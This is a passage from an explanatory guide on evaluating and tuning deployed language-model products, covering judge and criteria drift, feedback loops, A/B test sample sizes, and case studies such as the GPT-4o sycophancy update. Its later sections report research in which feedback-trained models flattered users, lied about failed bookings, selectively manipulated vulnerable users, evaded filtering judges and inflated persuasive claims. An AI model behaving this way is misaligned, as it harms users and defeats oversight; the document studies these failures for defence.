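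The repair depends on what changed. If every score has moved by a similar amount, the operator can correct for it. Sunkavalli removed the 133-point shift, on average, with 100 human-scored essays. If the new judge ranks answers in a different order, adjusting the old scores won't reproduce the new ones, and the operator has to score the old answers again. If the judge no longer distinguishes good answers from bad, Zhang and Yang advise against using it. They propose about 200 test calls to find out which of these has happened before the new judge scores anything important. Sunkavalli found that scoring the same 20 essays with both versions would usually reveal four of the five shifts, but detecting the smallest, of 19 points, took about 100 essays.

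A supplier can also change a judge without telling anyone, and then the operator sees only that scores have fallen. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, proposes a way to find out whether the judge or the product is responsible:

1. Before monitoring starts, people label 200 answers, which the operator sets aside.
2. For every five new answers that pass through the monitor, the current judge re-scores one of the 200.
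3. One statistical test watches for falling scores on new answers. Another watches the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels on the old ones.
4. If the second test also raises an alarm, either before the first or within the next 300 answers, the operator blames the judge. Otherwise it blames the product.

This works because a decline in the product cannot change answers it has already given. Li tested the method on two public datasets, with 60 simulated runs for each condition. When the judge changed from Gemini 3.1 Pro to the slightly more lenient 3.5 Flash, the method detected the change in all 60 runs on one dataset and 50 on the other, typically after about 500 new answers. With only 50 labelled answers, re-scored a quarter as often, it detected the change in 4 of 60 runs.

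A stricter judge is a harder test for Li's method because it makes a healthy product look worse. The method correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 such runs on one dataset and in all 120 on the other. In half of those runs the product had also got worse, but the method reports only the judge's change by design, so an operator has to check the product again after repairing the judge. Li also found that a common statistical test, repeated after every new score at the usual 5% threshold, raised a false alarm in 75% of runs where nothing had changed, because each repetition adds another chance of a false alarm.

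People have to label the old answers. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns that when models evaluate one another, their verdicts can become consistent while moving away from human judgement.

### Changes in people's standards

People also change how they grade. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners build automatic checks for a model that picked out well-known people and organisations from tweets. They needed criteria to grade the outputs, but worked them out by grading. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift.

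The drift took two forms, and the same five participants showed both. They wanted to add criteria when they saw a new type of bad output, and they reinterpreted the criteria they already had. Two of them began by failing any answer that contained something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more answers, they wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns. Another participant had a rule about hashtags, then saw that it did not cover the model sometimes turning "#Nike" into "Nike". One marked answers as bad, against their own opinion, to stay consistent with earlier grades, which makes the labels look reliable even though they no longer record what the grader thinks.

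The study was small, with sessions of up to 40 minutes and no deployed product. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) also found that people added criteria after reading outputs, often about formatting and readability, but asked whether their standards had really changed or they were reacting to quirks of those outputs. A new criterion belongs in the tuning loop's rubric if it reflects a real change in standards, but otherwise adding it would fit the rubric to one batch. The retailer could check by giving other staff a different batch and seeing whether they arrive at the same criterion.

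To detect such a change, the retailer needs to know how inconsistent its graders normally are. If a grader reverses 8% of her decisions when she regrades the same answers after a week and 20% after six months, the extra 12 points are evidence that her standard has moved. Comparing the reversals would show which way it moved.

Husain and Shankar conclude from criteria drift that an operator cannot define an evaluation once and hand it to an optimiser. An optimiser produces outputs that nobody has seen before. If people discover some of their criteria only by reading outputs, the score that guides the search must lack the criteria that these new outputs would reveal. For example, the retailer's staff may not think to forbid three-paragraph apologies until an optimiser finds that the judge scores them highly.

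Operators can respond to drift by relabelling from time to time. Shankar and colleagues suggest asking people to grade new production outputs and adapting the checks to match, and Husain and Shankar accept that an optimiser can be useful for final improvements once the evaluation is good. Relabelling is a reasonable answer if two conditions hold. First, graders must be free to change the rubric, because someone who can only fill in four existing scores can record a reinterpretation of a criterion but cannot add a new one. Second, relabelling must keep pace with releases. A loop that releases daily and relabels monthly will tune as many as thirty versions to a standard that people may have dropped.

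Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria ever settle, since participants were adapting them to the model's behaviour, which changes with every release. Teams would then have to keep relabelling. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) takes a similar view and presents a scoring tool that builds its rules from examples people have graded, instead of requiring the criteria in advance.

### When the loop changes its own data

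The changes described so far come from outside the system, but a deployed system also changes the data it later learns from. If the retailer's assistant requires no photograph and refunds every customer who writes "damaged", customers will learn to write it. The next batch of traces will contain more damage claims, including more false ones.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues named this effect in *Performative Prediction* (2020). Let *D*(*c*) be the data that the retailer would collect while running configuration *c*. A configuration *c*\* is stable if

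*c*\* = the configuration with the lowest average loss on *D*(*c*\*)

The loop searches the data that *c*\* has produced and picks *c*\* again. But *c*\* may still not be the best choice, because the best configuration is the one with the lowest loss on the data it would produce, and the loop has no access to the data that other configurations would have produced.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining settles at a single stable point if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model and the loss is smooth and bowl-shaped, with one lowest point. The loss in a search over prompts doesn't have this shape, so the proof doesn't guarantee that the retailer's loop will settle.

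The labels can depend on the system's output as well as on the requests. At SF Express, auditors see the system's recommendation before they decide, and the loop then uses their decisions as correct answers. Zha and colleagues warn that auditors may lean towards the recommendation, which would inflate the reported accuracy by an unknown amount. If auditors accepted a fifth of the wrong recommendations, a system with 70% accuracy would appear to have 76%, and the loop would learn from those errors as if they were correct. Zha and colleagues suggest having auditors decide some cases without seeing the recommendation.

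### Customers who leave

A loop can also appear to improve because dissatisfied users leave. Suppose 20% of the retailer's customers buy furniture, which has complicated return rules. The assistant serves these customers well 60% of the time, and 90% of them stay after each cycle. It serves everyone else well 90% of the time, and 99% of them stay. No new customers join, everyone writes equally often, and the assistant never changes.

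| | Start | After 10 cycles | After 20 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture buyers remaining, per 100 original customers | 20.0 | 7.0 | 2.4 |
| Other customers remaining | 80.0 | 72.4 | 65.4 |
| Furniture buyers' share of traffic | 20% | 8.8% | 3.6% |
| Average success | 84% | 87.4% | 88.9% |

After ten cycles, average success has risen by more than three points, although no one gets better service. The retailer has lost a fifth of its customers, including nearly two-thirds of its furniture buyers. Even if a newcomer replaced each customer who left, and a fifth of newcomers bought furniture, furniture buyers would fall to about 10% of traffic after ten cycles and eventually to 2.4%.

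The departures then affect what the loop chooses. Suppose the optimiser finds a prompt that serves furniture buyers well 80% of the time and everyone else 88% of the time. At the start, this prompt would score 86.4% against the current prompt's 84%, and the loop would adopt it. After ten cycles, the two would tie, because the few remaining furniture buyers would gain 20 points while everyone else would lose 2. After twenty, the current prompt would be ahead by 1.2 points. It has become a stable point because most of the furniture buyers left after it served them badly, and their results no longer lower its score.

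*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) analyses this kind of feedback. It shows that repeatedly minimising average error can make an initially fair system unfair to a minority, because each round gives less weight to a group that is shrinking. It proposes minimising error on the worst-served part of the data instead, which doesn't require the operator to know who belongs to which group.

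A retailer that knows its groups can use a simpler method, weighting each group's success rate by its original share. In the example, the weighted rate stays at 84% throughout, and the better prompt still scores higher. The retailer should also count how many customers return, since customers who leave produce no traces to sample.

### Training on model outputs

When a loop retrains a model's weights on answers that earlier versions wrote, the model's answers can become less varied. *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) calls the extreme case "model collapse". Rare kinds of answer disappear first. If each version learns from 1,000 answers by the previous version and reproduces their proportions exactly, a kind of answer that starts at one in a thousand may be missing from the first sample by chance. Once it is missing, no later version can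 produce it. The chance that it disappears within ten generations is about 84%.

Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each new generation on the previous one's output. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts real text, rose from about 20 to 28. When they kept 10% of the original text in every round, performance fell only slightly.

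Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) asked in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* what happens if new data join the old instead of replacing them. For linear regression, a simple model that they could analyse exactly, replacing the data each time makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations, so it is ten times as large after ten. If the data accumulate, each generation's noise makes up a shrinking share of the total, and the error grows by no more than

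1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64 times

In experiments with language models, error also kept rising when new data replaced the old and stayed bounded when the data accumulated.

Production loops differ from these experiments because people keep sending new requests and a judge or a person filters the answers. The requests therefore stay varied even if the answers do not, so full collapse is unlikely, but losing rare answers is still a real risk. Shopify retrains on old and new conversations together, which is the safer of the two arrangements. However, its examples include repairs that models wrote, which preserve less human information than the original text did in Shumailov's experiment.

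Keeping old human labels makes it harder to follow people's current standards, because a label from two years ago may record a preference that staff no longer hold. The retailer can avoid much of this problem by storing the original requests permanently and having people regrade the answers. The rare mattress return then stays in the training data with a label that follows current policy.

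## What do staff trials and A/B tests add?

Offline evaluation misses faults that nobody wrote a criterion for, and it can't show how people react to a new version. Before a full release, the retailer can look for these faults and observe reactions by having its staff use the new version (dogfooding) and running A/B tests on its customers.

### What staff notice

An employee who asks the refund assistant about her own order may be annoyed by something the judge's rubric doesn't forbid, and she can explain what bothered her. Shankar and colleagues found that people discover some criteria only by reading outputs, and staff trials can therefore supply some of these.

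But staff trials produce few conversations. Suppose 50 employees each have ten conversations a day with the candidate for five days, or 2,500 in total. They have a 92% chance of encountering a fault that affects one conversation in 1,000, but only a 22% chance of encountering one that affects one in 10,000. Staff also differ from customers. They know the refund policy, they describe problems in terms the system was designed to handle, and they rarely return a mattress or lie about damage. A longer trial won't reveal a fault that only appears in conversations staff never have.

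Staff may even be using different software from users. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes that made Claude Code, the company's coding agent, worse for some users in spring 2026. One was a bug that deleted the model's earlier reasoning, which normally stays in the conversation as a record of why the model made each edit. On 26 March, Anthropic released code that was meant to clear old reasoning once when a user came back after more than an hour, to make resuming cheaper. Instead, the code cleared it on every turn for the rest of the session. Users complained that Claude was forgetful, repeated itself and chose odd tools.

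The change had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and trial use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug appeared only in sessions left idle for over an hour. An unrelated experiment on Anthropic's internal servers made it harder to reproduce, and a separate change to how the product displayed reasoning hid it in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and fixed it on 10 April. It later had two of its models review the faulty code, along with the related code needed to understand it. Opus 4.7 found the bug and the older Opus 4.6 did not, so a better automatic reviewer might have caught what people missed.

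Another of the three faults was a line that Anthropic added to the prompt on 16 April. It limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic had found no problem in several weeks of internal testing or in a set of evaluations. After the complaints, engineers removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did, using a broader set of evaluations, and one of these evaluations showed a 3% drop. Anthropic withdrew the line on 20 April.

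A drop that small is almost impossible to notice in daily work. If it meant a fall in the success rate from 80% to 77%, a programmer would need to do about 2,900 tasks with each version to tell them apart reliably. At ten tasks a day, that would take more than a year per version.

Anthropic says that more of its staff will now use the exact public build, and that it will run broad evaluations for every change to the prompt. The evaluations are well suited to the prompt fault. Having staff use the public build would help with faults that don't show up in internal builds, but it might not have exposed the reasoning bug, since testing the public version didn't expose it.

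### How many users an A/B test needs

Random assignment in an A/B test gives both groups, on average, the same mix of customers, such as the same share of furniture buyers and of angry customers. Both groups also go through the same holidays and policy changes. If their outcomes differ by more than chance would explain, the new version is the likely cause. An A/B test can also measure outcomes that no judge can score reliably, such as whether a customer comes back.

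The retailer should assign each customer, rather than each request, to a version. Otherwise a customer could get the old version on Monday and the new one on Tuesday, and if she then complained, nobody could tell which version caused the complaint.

The number of customers needed in each group is about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rates under the old and new versions. The 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist to 5%. The 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a difference that does, which statisticians call 80% power. Suppose that 5% of the retailer's customers complain, and it wants to detect a fall to 4.75%. The formula gives

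7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.0452) / 0.0025² ≈ 116,000

so the test needs nearly 120,000 customers in each group. Because the difference is squared, an effect half as large needs about four times as many.

| What the test should detect | Customers per group | Expected cases, old and new |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints fall from 5% to 4.5% | 28,000 | 1,420 and 1,280 |
| Complaints fall from 5% to 4.75% | 116,000 | 5,820 and 5,530 |
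| A harm doubles from 1 to 2 in 10,000 | 235,000 | 24 and 47 |
| The same, if staff recognise half the cases | 470,000 | 24 and 47 |
| The same, if staff recognise every case but also raise one false alarm per 1,000 harmless conversations | 1,800,000 | 1,980 and 2,160 |

Complaints can be counted as they arrive, but someone has to recognise a harm before it can be counted. If the assistant talks a customer out of a refund she is legally owed, she may never know, and the A/B test will record her as satisfied. False alarms distort the count of harms more than missed cases do, because at a rate of one per 1,000 they outnumber the real harms under the old version by ten to one.

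If every request came from a different customer, splitting all traffic evenly would put 50,000 customers a day in each group. The retailer could then detect the fall in complaints in two or three days and the doubled harm in five. With only 5% of traffic on the new version, the same tests would take 12 days and about a month, respectively. A small canary release can therefore catch a badly broken version but is likely to miss one that is only slightly worse. A loop that releases every day can't run tests for that long. Even with half of all traffic on the new version, a one-day test would reliably detect an increase in a 1-in-10,000 harm only if the rate almost quadrupled.

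An average can also hide a fault that affects few requests. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes bugs that made Claude's answers worse in August and early September of that year. The first, on 5 August, sent 0.8% of requests for one model to servers set up for much longer conversations. On 25 August, a misconfiguration made other servers occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English questions. A change deployed around the same time exposed a compiler fault that sometimes made the model drop its most probable next word.

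Anthropic's usual checks include benchmarks, spot checks by engineers and release to small canary groups. Its evaluations didn't capture the decline users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread traffic across servers made the first bug much worse. At the peak, the bug affected 16% of that model's requests, and about 30% of the Claude Code users active in the period had at least one message sent to the wrong servers.

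The sample-size formula suggests why an early test could miss such a bug. If a misrouted request is 20 percentage points more likely to fail, misrouting 0.8% of traffic raises an overall failure rate of 15% to 15.16%. Detecting that increase takes about 780,000 requests in each group. But a user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again, so counting users who got several bad answers in a row would probably have revealed the bug sooner than averaging over everyone.

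### Peeking, novelty and false wins

The 5% limit on false results holds only if the operator looks at the results once, at the planned end. If software instead checks after each of ten equal batches of customers and stops as soon as the difference passes the threshold, it will wrongly find a difference between two identical versions about 19% of the time. The retailer can avoid this by fixing the number of customers in advance and checking only at the end, or by keeping the ten checks and using a stricter threshold of about 1% for each. It should still watch for severe harm every day, because stopping a good version by mistake only delays its release.

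Testing many versions multiplies the false wins. A version that is exactly as good as the current one has a 2.5% chance of winning by luck, since half of the 5% consists of false losses. If the retailer tests 20 such versions independently, it has a 40% chance of at least one false win. Now suppose that a loop tests 365 versions a year. The share of its wins that are false depends heavily on where its optimiser falls in Hu and Tang's range, from 4% to 39% real improvements:

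| Share of versions that are truly better | Real wins a year | False wins a year | False share of all wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39% | 114 | 6 | 5% |
| 4% | 12 | 9 | 43% |
| 4%, with ten checks per test | at most 15 | 34 | at least 69% |

The table assumes that the other versions are as good as the current one. Many of Hu and Tang's failed rewrites were worse. A worse version wins less often, but when it does win, customers get worse service and the records list the change as an improvement.

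The retailer could reduce false wins by using a stricter threshold. Testing each of 20 comparisons at 0.25% would keep the chance of any false result at 5%, but it would nearly double the number of customers needed per group. The retailer could also leave a small random group of customers on an old version for three months. If the loop has recorded twelve improvements in that time and these customers complain as often as everyone else, most of the improvements were probably luck or didn't last.

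Some real effects fade as the novelty wears off. Suppose a chattier assistant raises the share of customers who return by two points in the first week, and the effect halves every week after that. A one-week test would show a gain of two points, but the average over three months is 0.3 points. Other effects start low and grow, because people who are used to the old version dislike the new one until they learn it. The retailer can look for both patterns by plotting the effect against the number of days each customer has had the new version, and by checking customers who never used the old one.

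Harms that develop slowly are harder to detect. Meta's tests lasted a week, which is too short to show what happens to someone when a chatbot agrees with them every day.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that had done well in offline evaluations and A/B tests. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users at the expense of honesty or their interests. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

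OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024. For each one, its engineers often tested many small training changes separately and then combined them. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also found that ChatGPT's memory of a user made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

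Testing each change separately couldn't reveal a problem caused by their combination. Suppose the main reward takes two points off a flattering answer, and each of three new rewards adds 0.8. The answer still loses 1.2 points with any one of the new rewards, but it gains 0.4 with all three, so training starts to favour flattery. Only an evaluation that measured flattery in the combined model could detect the change.

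OpenAI's offline evaluations of the combined model, including those of behaviour, generally looked good. None of the evaluations used to approve releases measured sycophancy, although the company's published principles for its models discouraged it. In the A/B test, a small number of users got the new model and seemed to like it, based on comparisons of their ratings, their preferences between answers shown side by side, and how they used the product.

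Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) add that this was a comparison of several versions. Their New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, is based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers made many candidates, kept the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety, and tried those on users. Users preferred the answers from a version known as HH and were more likely to return daily.

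The A/B test was a weak check on the new reward because both depended on users' approval. Training had pushed the model towards answers that people rated highly, and the test compared candidates partly by user ratings, so if people like flattery, it would raise a model's score on both.

Before each release, experienced OpenAI staff talk to the model in what the company calls "vibe checks". Unlike staff who are dogfooding, they are there to judge the model rather than to get their own work done. OpenAI says that in this case some of them felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. But according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries's sources, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users, and set up a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy.

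The two accounts lead to different lessons. OpenAI needed a better way to turn testers' unease into something it could measure if that unease was vague, but it needed to give testers more authority if they had named the fault. Both accounts agree that OpenAI weighed the testers' doubts against the good results and released the model because users had liked it, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

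The release and its reversal took less than a week:

| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began the release |
| Friday 25 April | Completed it |
| Saturday 26 and Sunday 27 April | Monitored feedback and usage; by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong |
| Late on Sunday 27 April | Changed the system prompt to reduce the effect |
| Monday 28 April | Began returning to the previous version, which took about 24 hours |
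| Friday 2 May | Published its longer account |

Within a weekend, the wider public noticed the sycophancy that the A/B test had missed. Many more people were using the model, and they could describe the problem and compare examples. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. A person in an A/B test who gets one such answer may enjoy it or ignore it, and in both cases the test records no problem. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account, says that the company had relied too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

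Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the version OpenAI restored in the rollback, from late March, was also sycophantic, and that OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost gains in maths, science and coding. An A/B test against the current version can't reveal a fault that both versions share. If every update makes a model slightly more flattering, each test shows only the small change from that update. Leaving a group of users on a much older version would make it possible to measure the total change.

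Detecting this kind of harm also takes very large tests. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, though nobody can say how many the April update or its predecessor caused. Later in 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A 10% rise in that rate would mean another 56,000 people, but a test would need more than 2.3 million users in each group to detect it. Someone would also have had to look for the signs, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that when these conversations began, OpenAI was searching for problems such as fraud and foreign influence campaigns, but not for psychological distress.

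### What OpenAI has changed since

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, including deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a release, even when it can't measure them precisely and A/B tests look good. It also promised to add sycophancy evaluations, give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its A/B tests, offer some users an optional early trial, and announce even subtle updates. The developer Simon Willison had called OpenAI's first account thin but welcomed this one. In a blog post with the same title, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, Willison (2025) says the biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over the vibe checks.

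Three months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported the first results. OpenAI had scored answers for sycophancy in conversations that resembled real traffic and used the score as a reward in training. On an offline evaluation where lower is better, the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052 and the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

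The A/B figures are the stronger evidence because they come from a random sample of answers to real users. But OpenAI doesn't say whether the same grader supplied the reward and measured the improvement. If it did, training may partly have taught the model to avoid the kinds of flattery that this grader recognises. In an important change of method, the A/B test measured flattery directly instead of inferring quality from users' approval.

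In October 2025, OpenAI updated the model again with help from more than 170 mental health experts, which reduced unsatisfactory responses to people in distress by 65% to 80%, according to its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025). But commercial pressure continued. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some users found GPT-5 cold, and that the head of ChatGPT told staff that month that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a goal of raising daily users by 5% by year's end. Daily return was one of the measures on which HH had won.

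OpenAI has since added a test between offline evaluation and release. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how OpenAI takes recent conversations, removes the old model's last reply and has the candidate model write a new one. A grader model then counts the unwanted replies. The test can cover far more conversations than staff could have, and it doesn't expose users to harm because they never see the candidate's replies. OpenAI says the method can't measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages.

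Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, compared these forecasts with what happened after release. Across three releases, there were 13 cases in which the rate of disallowed content changed by at least half between one model and the next. Replay predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, and OpenAI's existing set of difficult prompts did so in seven. For GPT-5.4, though, replay was no better overall than assuming that the rates of all 20 kinds of misbehaviour would not change.

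One of its misses resembled the April problem. Replies that encouraged emotional reliance rose from 12.6 per 100,000 under GPT-5.2 to 32.1 under GPT-5.4, while the forecast was a slight fall to 10.6. An A/B test using the same grader could have detected a rise that large with about 92,000 replies in each group, if the replies were independent. Replay covers only one reply at a time, so it can't show how a user and a model influence each other over weeks. This limitation may not explain the miss. Williams and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement in early experiments with longer simulations, and they attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product.

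Replay also needs someone to define the fault first, or an audit that can discover it. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes using reasoning models to find unknown faults from users' responses. This should work well for faults that make people object, but it is less promising for flattery, because many users respond to it with thanks.

### When the numbers and the testers disagree

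OpenAI's experts noticed a fault that didn't show up in its numbers, but Anthropic's staff used faulty versions of Claude Code without noticing anything wrong. An objection from testers is therefore much more informative than their silence. Suppose that one candidate in ten has a serious fault, and that testers object to half of the faulty candidates and a tenth of the sound ones. An objection then raises the chance of a serious fault from 10% to 36%, while silence lowers it only to 6%.

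At 36%, the testers' objection is still more likely to be wrong than right. They may prefer the version they know, or dislike a style that customers find helpful. A permanent veto would block many good versions, but a short delay to investigate does little harm. The retailer should pause the release, ask the testers for examples, and then write a question that other people can answer about any output, such as "Does this reply agree with a claim that the customer's own order record contradicts?"

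Staff can then answer that question for a random mix of replies from both versions, without knowing which version produced each one. If the fault has grown from 10% to 20% of replies, about 200 replies from each version are enough to detect the increase with 80% power. Two people could read all 400 in a day. OpenAI's testers were worried about a change that users noticed within a weekend, so a check of this size might well have confirmed it before release.

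If the check confirms the fault, the retailer should hold the version back even if customers liked it, and add the question to its offline evaluation. If the check finds nothing, the retailer can release the version to a small share of customers and include the question among the A/B test's measures. If the result is unclear, or the testers can't explain their concern, the decision should depend on whether the harm could be undone. The retailer can correct a refund that is too small, but a company whose product gives health advice can't undo encouragement to stop taking a medicine, so it has reason to wait even if the objection is vague.

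The retailer should also decide before the test which measures can block a release. Once a version has done better on daily use, people who want to ship it will find reasons to dismiss the testers' concerns. OpenAI's promise to block releases on qualitative signals is useful for this reason, although it doesn't specify how strong a signal has to be.

Some disagreements are about what the product should do, and a larger sample won't resolve them. Anthropic's third change in spring 2026 led to such a disagreement. On 4 March, it lowered Claude Code's default amount of reasoning because its tests had found that the lower setting gave slightly less intelligent results and much shorter waits on most tasks. Going by the published account, those measurements were correct. But users said they would rather wait for better answers, and Anthropic restored the higher setting on 7 April. Users could have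 changed the setting themselves all along, and Anthropic had made it easier to find, but most had kept the default.

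## What unwanted behaviour can the loop teach?

OpenAI's GPT-4o update became more flattering partly because users rewarded flattery, and Cursor's Composer began asking needless questions because its reward favoured them. Both companies found these effects in products that were changing in several ways at once, so it is hard to tell how much any one kind of feedback contributed. In a controlled experiment, researchers design the feedback themselves, tune a model on it, and compare the result with the original.

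### Learning which users to manipulate

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, ran an early experiment of this kind. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and had other language models play the users. The simulated users talked to the current version and rated it, training made well-rated replies more likely, and the new version went back to the users. The conversations started from about 128,000 different prompts in four settings:

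| Setting | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|
| A user wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs | Encourage it |
| A booking fails, but the user can't see the error | Claim that the booking succeeded, or question whether the user should travel |
| A user is unsure about trying something risky, such as smoking | Leave out the risks |
| A user asks about politics | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

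The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. At first all the simulated users rewarded it, which is unrealistic for the conversations about personal problems. Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the users in that setting vulnerable, meaning that they gave good ratings to replies that encouraged them. The model learned to encourage those users while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. It distinguished the groups by the background information in the conversation, even when that information did not describe the vulnerable users as gullible.

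Even a small minority of vulnerable users is enough for a model to earn more reward by treating them differently. Suppose good advice earns +1 from ordinary users and −1 from vulnerable ones, and encouragement earns the reverse. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a model that gives everyone good advice averages 0.96, and one that encourages everyone averages −0.96. A model that gives ordinary users good advice and encourages vulnerable ones averages 1. The extra reward shrinks with the size of the vulnerable group, but it is never negative.

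Behaviour this selective is hard to detect. On standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored the same as the original, probably because the tests lacked the cues that trigger the behaviour. A random sample of production replies can also miss the behaviour because it is rare. The retailer could reduce this risk by sampling separately from groups that might receive different treatment, such as customers who seem confused about their rights.

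Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to mix ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up as much as 75% of the data, they did little to stop the harmful behaviour, but they improved the model's scores on the standard tests. An operator who relied on those tests would have underestimated the problem.

The second remedy was a judge, GPT-4o-mini, that removed conversations with harmful replies before training. The team tried giving it a general instruction, a list of principles and a five-point scale of harm, and also used the rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was consistently best. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model then learned to talk users out of travelling, which the judge was worse at recognising. The survey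 *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a similar process more generally, in which unwanted behaviour can change form or become hidden as a model and its evaluator adapt to each other.

Reading the model's reasoning was not a reliable check either. When Williams and colleagues had the trained model reason before replying, it almost always justified the harmful reply as good for the user.

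The main weakness of the experiment is that the researchers designed the simulated users to reward harm. They acknowledge that the risky-choices setting is unrealistic. The conversations also lasted only one or two exchanges, because training on longer ones was unstable. However, real users do sometimes reward bad behaviour. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reports a case from real logs in which a user responded positively after getting a model to break its safety rules. One case doesn't establish how common this is, but the 2% result suggests that such feedback can matter even if it is rare.

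Model size is less of a concern, since Williams and colleagues found similar effects in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. Later work has tested much larger models, checked some results with real people, and found that feedback can change behaviour without retraining.

### Selection for what nobody measures

An optimiser keeps whatever scores well, regardless of the reason. Suppose 1% of an assistant's replies contain an invented detail, and these replies win 60% of comparisons with ordinary ones. Each round pairs replies at random and keeps the winners, and the next version of the assistant invents details at the same rate as those winners. The share of replies with invented details then rises to 6% after ten rounds and 29% after twenty. This looks like steady improvement if the operator records only wins.

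Not every scoring error has this effect. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that if a judge adds the same amount to every score, the ranking doesn't change, so the optimiser cannot exploit the error. A judge that overrates every answer equally is therefore safer in a search than one that is right on average but overrates confident answers.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what happens when models compete for an audience's approval. They had Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people, played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning messages. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments.

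The instructions told the models to stay truthful, but the audience saw only the messages and could not check them against the facts. For example, one pitch written after training said that a watch case was made of silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material. GPT-4o then checked messages about 1,024 new products, candidates and stories for problems. These are the shares it flagged before training and after training with the second method:

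| Problem | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Populism in campaign statements | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

Nine of the ten rates rose, which supports El and Zou's argument that competition can make messages less honest, but most of the rises are small. Misrepresentation in Llama's pitches rose by about three pitches in 1,024, which could easily be chance. The clearest rise is in Qwen's posts, where the number containing disinformation rose from about 17 to 49. El and Zou report this as a 188.6% increase, which is correct but makes the rise sound larger than it is because the starting rate was low. Disinformation in Llama's posts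 fell by 29%, even though the audience preferred the new posts.

El and Zou's summary pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with 14% more deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. The method with the 6.3% gain increased misrepresentation by 5.7%. The "sales" figure means that the trained model won about 56% of comparisons with the original, where 50% would be a tie.

The researchers also tested the trained Llama model's persuasiveness on real people, who preferred its pitches to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%). The gain in persuasion was therefore not limited to simulated customers. The test didn't measure whether people noticed the false claims.

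### Prompts, memories and workflows

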